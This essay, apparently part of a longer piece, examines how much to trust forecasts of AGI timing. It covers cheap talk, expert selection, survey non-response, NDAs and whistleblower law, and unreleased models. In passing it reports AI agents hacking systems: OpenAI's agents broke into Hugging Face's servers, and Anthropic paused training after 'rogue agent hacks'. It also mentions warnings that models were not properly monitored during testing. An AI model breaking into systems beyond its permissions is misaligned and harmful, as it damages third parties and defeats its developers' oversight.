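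(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.01 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 8%.

A listener can expect to hear a company leader say "not soon" only 13% of the time, but that forecast deserves much more attention than "soon" because it goes against the leader's own interest.

The result depends heavily on how often the leader would say "soon" if that were false, and nobody knows this number. The table varies it and keeps the other assumptions the same.

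| Chance of saying "soon" if it is false | Listener's probability after "soon" | Listener's probability after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 2% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 85% | 22% | 8% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

The arithmetic is the same whether the leader lies or sincerely believes the profitable forecast. Hearing the same forecast from several leaders doesn't help much either. With the 85% figure, five leaders who each said "soon" would raise the probability only to 30%, even if they had reached their views independently.

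### Why an exact date may tell you little

Real leaders can name any year they like, but this may convey no more than a choice between "soon" and "not soon". The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982. They studied "cheap talk", messages that bring the sender no direct loss and that nobody can verify, between a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it.

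To apply their model to AGI, suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years and that a company leader knows the date. A reader wants to estimate the date correctly, but the leader wants the reader's estimate to be two years too early. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want.

If readers took dates at face value, a leader who knew that AGI was ten years away would say eight. Readers who understood this would add two years to whatever the leader said. The leader would then say six, and so on, which is why exact dates cannot stay believable.

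A leader's forecast can be credible if it is vaguer. Suppose the leader says only "within 14 years" or "later than that", and the reader takes the middle of each range, estimating 7 years or 17. A leader who knows that the answer is 14 would like the reader to think 12, which is five years from either estimate, so the leader has no preference between the two messages. The leader prefers to say "within 14 years" if the true date is earlier and "later than that" if it is later. Both messages are therefore honest, and the reader can believe them.

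In general, let *b* be the gap between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole range (here 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1). The largest number of different messages that can remain believable is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

The further apart the interests are, the less precise the information becomes. A one-year gap allows three messages and a two-year gap allows two. Once the gap reaches five years, only one message is possible, so nothing the leader says is informative. The leader can still name a year in an interview, but with a two-year gap, "three years" and "eight years" would both mean only "within 14 years".

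Unlike in the model, real leaders do not know the date, and readers do not know exactly how biased the leaders are. Leaders can also damage their reputations or end up in court over what they say, so their forecasts have some consequences for them. But the model is still a good reason not to read much into the difference between a leader who says two years and one who says four.

### "They profit, so ignore them"

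Many people dismiss company leaders' forecasts altogether. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders of AI companies profit when people expect powerful AI soon.
2. People who profit from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. A claim that someone would make either way is no evidence.
4. So outsiders should ignore what these leaders say about dates.

The first premise is mostly right, despite the opposing interests, and the third is also right, as the last row of the table shows. The second is the weakest because it requires leaders to be just as likely to say "soon" when it is false as when it is true, which seems too strong. Leaders see unreleased models, and a leader whose company's latest training run had failed would probably sound at least slightly less confident. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours does not dismiss leaders' forecasts, though it also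 warns of hype and fundraising.

Even if every premise held, the listener's estimate would stay at 20%. People often go further and treat the profit motive as a sign that AGI is *not* coming soon. That does not follow, because drug companies also profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work.

Some people with no frontier company to finance also expect rapid progress, so fundraising cannot explain their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has long warned that AGI could arrive within years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and Gizmodo counts him among the experts who think it is imminent. Their views are still imperfect evidence, because former employees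 may keep shares, people can benefit from a reputation for warnings, and those who joined an AI company may already have expected rapid progress.

### The training delay

A claim is more credible when the person making it also takes an action that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who didn't believe it. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,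 2026). If a company led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would put back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He expected more from Amodei's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Keeping that promise while AI took over AI research would, he estimated, delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

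Lifland's estimate concerns the delay's effect on the world, not its cost to Anthropic. A delay can be expensive for one company yet barely change when dangerous AI arrives. But there are reasons to think the cost was modest too. Better security is worth having anyway, and the announcement may have earned Anthropic goodwill with legislators just as Amodei was proposing rules that would bind its rivals. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Outsiders also have only Amodei's word that training would otherwise have begun in November.

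The November delay is still better evidence than Anthropic's earlier pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes how the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. Almost any company would have felt pressure to do that, whatever its leaders believed, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. The first version of Claude, Anthropic's model, may be a stronger precedent. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

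These decisions make it less likely that Amodei is lying about how powerful AI will soon become. They do much less to rule out motivated belief, since a person who has talked himself into expecting AGI will pay to prepare for it just as readily as someone with good evidence. Even a listener who is certain that Amodei is sincere would still have to ask how often a sincere person in his job would expect AGI soon if it were far away.

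## Who becomes an AI expert, and whose opinions get collected

People who expect AGI soon have more reason than others to spend their careers on it. A company leader who sincerely forecasts an early date may have held that view before there was any money in it, and the leader's staff may have applied because they shared it. Because of this selection effect, the average opinion of the people whose views get collected can differ greatly from that of the whole group they came from, even if nobody lies.

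### A worked example

Suppose that AI researchers' estimates of the time left until AGI follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 10. Researchers who estimate less than 20 years join an AI company, and the rest do not. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of all the values below a cutoff *c* is

μ − σ × φ(α) ÷ Φ(α), where α = (*c* − μ) ÷ σ.

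Here φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of its area to the left of α. With a cutoff of 20 years, α is −0.5, φ(α) is 0.352 and Φ(α) is 0.309. The company's staff therefore average

25 − 10 × 0.352 ÷ 0.309 ≈ 13.6 years.

The 69% of researchers who stay out have an average forecast of 30.1 years. A journalist who polled both groups would find that their average forecasts differ by more than 16 years and might attribute the gap to secret results or valuable shares, but the example includes neither.

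In practice, researchers' career choices depend on much more than when they expect AGI. If researchers who estimate less than 20 years are only three times as likely to join as the others, the average estimate among staff is 20.6 years, a shift of about 4 years instead of 11. Nobody has measured how strongly beliefs about AGI influence career choices, so we don't know how many years to add to a company's forecast.

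The staff may be right. Perhaps they joined because they understood the evidence before other people did. But they would agree with one another just as much if they had misunderstood it, so an outsider can learn little from their agreement.

### Entering AI, joining a company and leaving it

Selection starts when people choose a field, since they tend to choose one they expect to succeed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection effect makes experts' median dates earlier by "less than a few decades", and probably by about two decades. That estimate is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it comes from a time when far fewer people went into AI for the salary. Today's researchers don't all believe in AGI. In a survey described by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of AI researchers agreed that their field would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed.

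People who give up on AI also drop out of the surveys. Grace and colleagues surveyed only researchers who had published in the previous year. Of those who answered, 60% said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said the first half. AI probably did speed up, but researchers whose areas stalled were also more likely to have stopped publishing.

Joining a frontier company probably selects for people who expect AGI early more strongly than entering the field does, though the evidence is thin. Murphy and colleagues found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between LEAP's professional groups, and about 20 would be expected by chance. That counts against a large gap between industry and everyone else. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for the leading companies, and people can work in the rest of the industry without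 believing in AGI.

Departures could shift the average forecast among a company's staff either way, because some people leave when they decide AGI is far off and others leave because they fear it is close. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers there feared this outcome, according to Common Dreams.

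Each resignation like this moves someone with an early forecast from the company into the public debate. But some worried employees stay. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Employees who leave because they find progress disappointing rarely announce it, so nobody knows which kind of departure is more common.

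### Staying in academia

Researchers who expect AGI to arrive late are probably more likely to stay at universities. Some academics doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI. Others built their careers on different methods, and an early date would mean that a rival approach had succeeded. Many lack the computing power to work with the largest models, so they use smaller ones that fail more often.

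This account is plausible, but little data supports it. Many academics stay for the teaching or the freedom. Just over half of LEAP's computer scientists are professors, and the group's forecasts did not differ systematically from those of industry staff. Still, people who distrust company employees because of how they came to their jobs should be just as cautious about a sceptical professor.

### Colleagues who think alike

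People who work together see the same results and hear the same arguments at lunch, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of *n* people is only as good as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4.8. Adding more colleagues can never raise it above 5.

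*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July appeal for government help in pacing AI, lists 1,386 signatories from frontier companies. It warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. If the signatories' errors had a correlation of 0.2, their shared judgement would be worth about five independent opinions. The list also does not show how many colleagues read the statement and chose not to sign.

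Nobody has measured this correlation among AI researchers, but two of AI Impacts' results suggest that social circles matter. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, although both groups published at the same conferences. The organisers also asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about that date. Of these, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". Yet researchers' forecasts for this milestone varied widely, so some probably misjudged what is typical. People who mostly talk to like-minded colleagues would make this mistake, though others might too.

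Conformity can also affect what people are willing to say in public. Coxon, a former employee, claims that executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private because they want to sound sensible. If so, insiders' public statements may understate how soon they expect dangerous AI, whereas outsiders usually suspect them of hype. This is only one person's account, though, and it is more about how afraid insiders are than about when they expect dangerous AI.

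### Who gets an invitation

Survey organisers decide whose opinions count as expert, and they do it in very different ways.

| Group | How people came to take part | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Invitation to every author the organisers could reach from six publication venues | 2047, for all tasks |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Invitation to experts whom leaders would be likely to consult | 2050, if before 2100 |
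| Forecasters in an open survey about 2025 | Volunteered | 2030, for all cognitive tasks |

The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its definition leaves out physical work, which explains part of the 17-year gap between the volunteers and AI Impacts' researchers. Much of the rest is probably self-selection, since people who forecast AI for fun are likely to expect a lot to happen soon. Their success on short-range questions does not show who is right about the later date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

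AI Impacts' rule for choosing experts is the easiest to check, because anyone can look up who published where. But it misses company researchers who no longer publish, which probably makes its forecast dates later. LEAP's rule favours prominent people, and it is hard to say in which direction that biases its forecasts. Its largest group is policy specialists, many of whom presumably chose to work on AI because they expected it to matter. LEAP's professions gave similar forecasts, but they could still share a bias, because every panelist had agreed to answer questions about AI month after month.

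Forecasts can differ greatly depending on which group is asked. Grace and colleagues cite results from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting exercise in which groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The last group may know the most about the subject, but its members may also have chosen it because they were already worried.

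### Are superforecasters selected for the right skill?

Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so the title "superforecaster" reflects a lasting skill. People disagree about whether that skill carries over to questions about AI.

Some AI safety researchers think that being a superforecaster does not make someone an expert on AI progress. They point out that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and some who have discussed AI with superforecasters found that the forecasters knew few of the main arguments. Becoming a superforecaster also takes the patience to answer many questions, which has nothing to do with understanding AI.

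Defenders of superforecasters reply that the arrival of AGI depends on regulation and investment as well as technology, and that no AI specialist has a proven record on all three. They add that critics who call superforecasters ignorant are partly judging them for disagreeing with the critics' own views. That is a fair complaint about the conversations, but the benchmark forecasts were wrong regardless of the critics' views.

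In LEAP's spring 2026 round, superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. If selecting superforecasters for their skill at geopolitical questions once made them too cautious about AI, that effect no longer shows in their AGI dates.

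### Who answers

AI Impacts has published an unusually detailed account of who did and did not answer its 2023 survey. The organisers collected about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts, a larger survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

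A survey with a low response rate can still be fairly accurate, depending on why people answered. The earlier bell curve had a mean of 25 years. If 18% of the researchers with dates before the mean answer, and 12% of those with later dates, the overall response rate is 15% and the respondents average 23.4 years, only 1.6 years too early. If only the 15% of researchers with the earliest dates answer, the response rate is the same, but the respondents average about 9.5 years.

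The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They also tested payment on two pilot groups, each with 5% of the addresses. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone that amount. Payment helps because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject.

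Recipients could still see three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and the third page mentioned human extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering a question. Even if all of them left because of the subject, they were few compared with the more than 15,000 who never opened it. Of those who began answering, 95% finished, compared with only 73% in the 2022 round, which is a reason for some caution about changes between the two rounds.

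AI Impacts also looked up the sex and education of many people who had not responded. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate. They generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Since they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier, their lower response rate made the combined date slightly too late. The error is at most 16% of 11 years, or less than two years, whatever their share of the field.

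Many critics worry instead that people who fear AI were more eager to answer. AI Impacts checked this by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample, so the headline figure does not depend on people with a special interest in the danger.

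Some researchers may have refused because they disliked the survey. A very small informal poll suggested that this could explain about 10% of the refusals, or 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of these people were more sceptical than every respondent, and the other refusals had nothing to do with opinion, the correction would be small, with the true median at about the 55th percentile of the answers received.

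Nobody can check that second assumption. AI Impacts compared the backgrounds of people who did and did not respond, but it could not compare their opinions. Among researchers who had barely thought about AGI, those who accepted $50 to answer questions about it may differ from those who deleted the email. The check on interest also concerned the chance of extinction, not the date of human-level AI. It makes a large bias in the risk figure unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against bias in the 2047 date. No analysis of non-response can correct for selection that happened earlier, when people decided whether to become AI researchers.

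### Who asks, and who gets quoted

Many people who organise these surveys do so because they worry about AI, and this affects the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich, who objected that some of AI Impacts' questions required respondents to assume that human-level AI will eventually exist, which not all researchers accept. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it, and people who feel as he does may ignore the next invitation.

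Readers of the *2022 AI expert survey results* noticed that the survey carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could cause extinction. One asked whether this had influenced who took part, and was told there were no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it. AI Impacts has since reported that response rates are similar across different logos and affiliations, which makes the logo a less likely source of bias.

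Journalists then choose which experts to quote. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to announce it and makes a dull interview. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that published predictions are less than a decade earlier than they would otherwise be, though this too was a judgement. Zeteo's article on Coxon's resignation presented nine experts, all of whom warned that AI could kill everyone very soon. Coxon's post had 24 million views. But the press also covers sceptics, and Gizmodo's headline on LEAP was that the average expert disagreed with Big Tech. News coverage therefore probably exaggerates how many experts hold extreme views on either side, while favouring early dates overall.

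Even a report of a survey can omit how the respondents were chosen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's summary describes them only as "artificial intelligence researchers". In the survey that Tech Brew covered in 2025, four in ten respondents said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible. Researchers may have grown more worried since then, or the new survey's organisers may have invited researchers who were already more worried. To tell which, a reader would need to know who was invited to each survey and how many of them responded.

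## Confidentiality agreements and what employees may say

Even a representative survey of AI company staff would collect only the answers their contracts allow. Employees routinely agree to keep their employer's secrets, and some have also agreed never to criticise the company.

### Facts, criticism and money

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars employees from sharing confidential information, which can include the evidence behind their forecasts. An engineer who has signed one may tell a journalist that AGI will arrive by 2029, but not that the forecast is based on an unreleased model's test scores. The agreement normally still applies after the engineer leaves the company.

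A non-disparagement agreement hides criticism, so a former employee who has signed one cannot safely write that the company's forecasts are hype.

Trade-secret law also keeps facts from the public, and it applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can easily meet that test, but an employee's opinion about when AGI will arrive almost certainly can't.

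Employees may withhold both facts and criticism for fear of losing money. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which "vests" once the employee has earned it. If a company can cancel vested equity, staff have a reason to avoid saying anything that might annoy management, even if their contracts allow them to say it. The fear of losing their jobs has the same effect.

Non-disparagement agreements probably also skew the forecasts the public hears. An employee who says AGI is very close flatters the company, while one who says the chief executive's date is far too early criticises it. Insiders' public forecasts would therefore lean towards early dates. The agreements would also suppress warnings about danger, since these are criticism too, but nobody has measured either effect.

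### OpenAI's exit terms

Piper (May 2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

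Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, had resigned that April and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a contemporary account of the departures, the equity made up 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but an NDA still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

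Sam Altman apologised the day after the story appeared. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. But departing staff had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not enforce it, so the threat could still keep them quiet.

OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and released former employees from one-sided non-disparagement agreements. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a post about the affair, doubted that every former employee had been released. Nobody had confirmed it, and anyone still bound by an agreement could not say so.

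In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that their broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up, and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks and to set up anonymous ways to report those risks. The letter contained no unpublished results, and its signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

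The following month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC, the American securities regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get its consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. SEC rules already barred companies from obstructing reports of possible securities violations, so the complaint had a firmer legal basis than one based on a general fear of AI.

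### What the law protects in late 2026

Legislators have since written rules specifically for AI companies. The main American example is California's SB 53, which passed in 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers may not adopt or enforce any contract, including an NDA, that prevents the disclosures the law protects.

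Those disclosures are fairly narrow. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of it, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

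Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility for protection. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. The law does require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must also update the employee monthly and pass the reports to its directors at least quarterly.

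In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the directive's protection against retaliation took effect for these breaches in August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals in August 2026. They prefer Grassley's bill to SB 53 because it would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring employees to predict 50 casualties. According to the National Whistleblower Center, employees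 could not sign away their rights under the bill, and those who faced retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Covered employees; all employees for breaches of the act | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
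| AI Act and whistleblower directive, EU | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US (proposed) | Current and former employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific dangers | The company and federal authorities |

All three deal with danger or lawbreaking, and a forecast of AI progress usually reports neither. Suppose an engineer sees test results suggesting that AI will be able to do most office work within two years, and wants to publish them. The results do not reveal a violation of the law or a particular danger, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public. If the engineer also feared a catastrophe and held a job that SB 53 covers, they could tell California's attorney general, but that would not give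 other forecasters access to the results.

An engineer who knows that progress has stalled at a listed company may have more protection than one who knows it has sped up. If the company's leaders told investors otherwise, that might be securities fraud, which the engineer could report to the SEC. Even then, the public might not hear about it for years.

### The firings of October 2026

Laws against retaliation are hard to use because the employee has to show why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denies doing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation.

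Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns.

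The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. METR is a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter.

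Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. If they think they could be fired for even authorised conversations with an evaluator, they will share less than their contracts allow. The three researchers said they feared this. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

### What silence is worth

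Outsiders sometimes argue that if anything alarming were happening inside an AI company, somebody would have said so. The strength of this argument depends on how freely employees can talk.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is hiding something alarming. If it is, there is a 60% chance that a member of staff would speak up. If it isn't, nobody says anything. After hearing nothing, the outsider should lower the probability to

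(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 15%.

Now suppose contracts cut the chance of someone speaking up to 10%. Silence then leaves the probability at

(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 28%.

In the first case silence halved the outsider's worry, and in the second it barely changed it.

The number of people who know also matters. If 20 people know and each independently has a 4.5% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. Cutting each person's chance to 0.5% lowers the total to about 10%. But if 200 people know, even a 0.5% chance each gives a 63% chance that someone speaks, and silence becomes reassuring again. In practice, colleagues' decisions are not independent, since one frightening dismissal can silence all of them. Still, an outsider can infer more from silence about something that half the company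 would have noticed than about a result that only one small team would have seen.

Employees may raise an alarm inside a company while outsiders hear nothing, so the silence before the Hugging Face break-in should not have reassured anyone. Constantin reports, citing the Democrats' letter, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This single case doesn't show how often such warnings stay inside a company.

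A contract can make silence worthless as evidence but can't make it evidence of something alarming, so people who treat silence as a sign of a cover-up go too far the other way. In the example, silence never raises the probability above the original 30%. NDAs cover disappointing training runs as well as impressive ones, so an outsider who learns that staff cannot talk has no reason to move a forecast for AGI in either direction.

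Silence is more informative when someone without a contract could easily speak. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in February 2024 and, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, answered "no comment" when asked why. People who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement could not admit that it existed, but anyone who had refused could say so, as Kokotajlo did. A "no comment" was therefore some evidence that a person had signed, though some people just prefer not to discuss a former employer. It gave no indication of what the agreement kept them from saying.

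### Why companies keep secrets

A rival who learns which training method worked can skip all the experiments that failed. If companies could not prevent this, they would have less reason to pay for the experiments. They also have to worry about theft. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs, and that the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

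People who fear AI have their own reason to want some secrecy, because evidence that a method works could speed up every company that reads it. Even from a test score alone, competitors can learn that a big improvement is possible and worth looking for.

These are good arguments for NDAs and trade-secret law. They do little to justify a lifelong ban on criticism, since a critic who reveals no secrets gives rivals nothing to copy. They are also weaker reasons for keeping results secret than for keeping methods secret. A company could publish how long a task its unreleased model can complete without explaining how it trained the model, and competitors would gain much less from that than from the model's design.

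### Opinions without evidence

Many employees publish forecasts despite these agreements, but the public mostly doesn't see the evidence behind them. Amodei, Hubinger and the employees who signed July's appeal for help in pacing AI all gave their opinions publicly while working at frontier companies.

Readers still lose a lot when employees can share a forecast but not the evidence behind it. For example, two employees might both forecast AGI by 2029, one after watching an unreleased model finish a month of research by itself, and the other after reading the same public benchmark results as everyone else. Their NDAs let them share the date but not their reasons. A reader has to give the two forecasts the same weight, which is too little for the first and too much for the second. Outside experts can't help, because they haven't seen the model either.

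An anonymous survey can recover a little of the information that employees may not disclose, because they can let a secret result influence a probability without describing it. But a few insiders can hardly move the median of a large panel, even if they all know something the others do not. LEAP's first rounds, for example, included 20 employees of leading AI companies among 339 experts.

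## Unreleased models and unpublished results

A frontier AI company has models it hasn't released and methods it hasn't published, so outsiders would know less than the company even if no contract restricted what its employees could say. The company also knows how much computing power it used to train each model, which outsiders have to estimate. People who forecast from public information therefore start with an outdated picture of the company's progress, and they don't know how outdated it is.

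### What the public sees late

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Outsiders learned one result and could not test the model on anything else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before others had such a capable hacking tool. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

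The public at least knew that those models existed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in an August 2026 risk report that its staff were already heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The size of its lead depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second result matters more to someone forecasting how fast AI will speed up AI research.

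Outsiders can also be wrong about models they use every day. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute (the number of operations used to train it) had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Misjudging how much compute a model's training used can distort a forecast even though everyone can see how well the model performs. Suppose outsiders think the training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶. They will underrate the efficiency of the training methods by a factor of three. They may then expect progress to stall when companies can no longer afford much larger data centres, because they underestimate how much of the progress came from better methods. However, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the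 most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage would also slow the search for better methods.

Companies can also run a given model for longer, or in more copies, than a customer could afford. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that companies use about 10,000 times more compute with their own AIs than the public does.

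### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment of this hidden progress came from the nonprofit evaluator METR. On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, it published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

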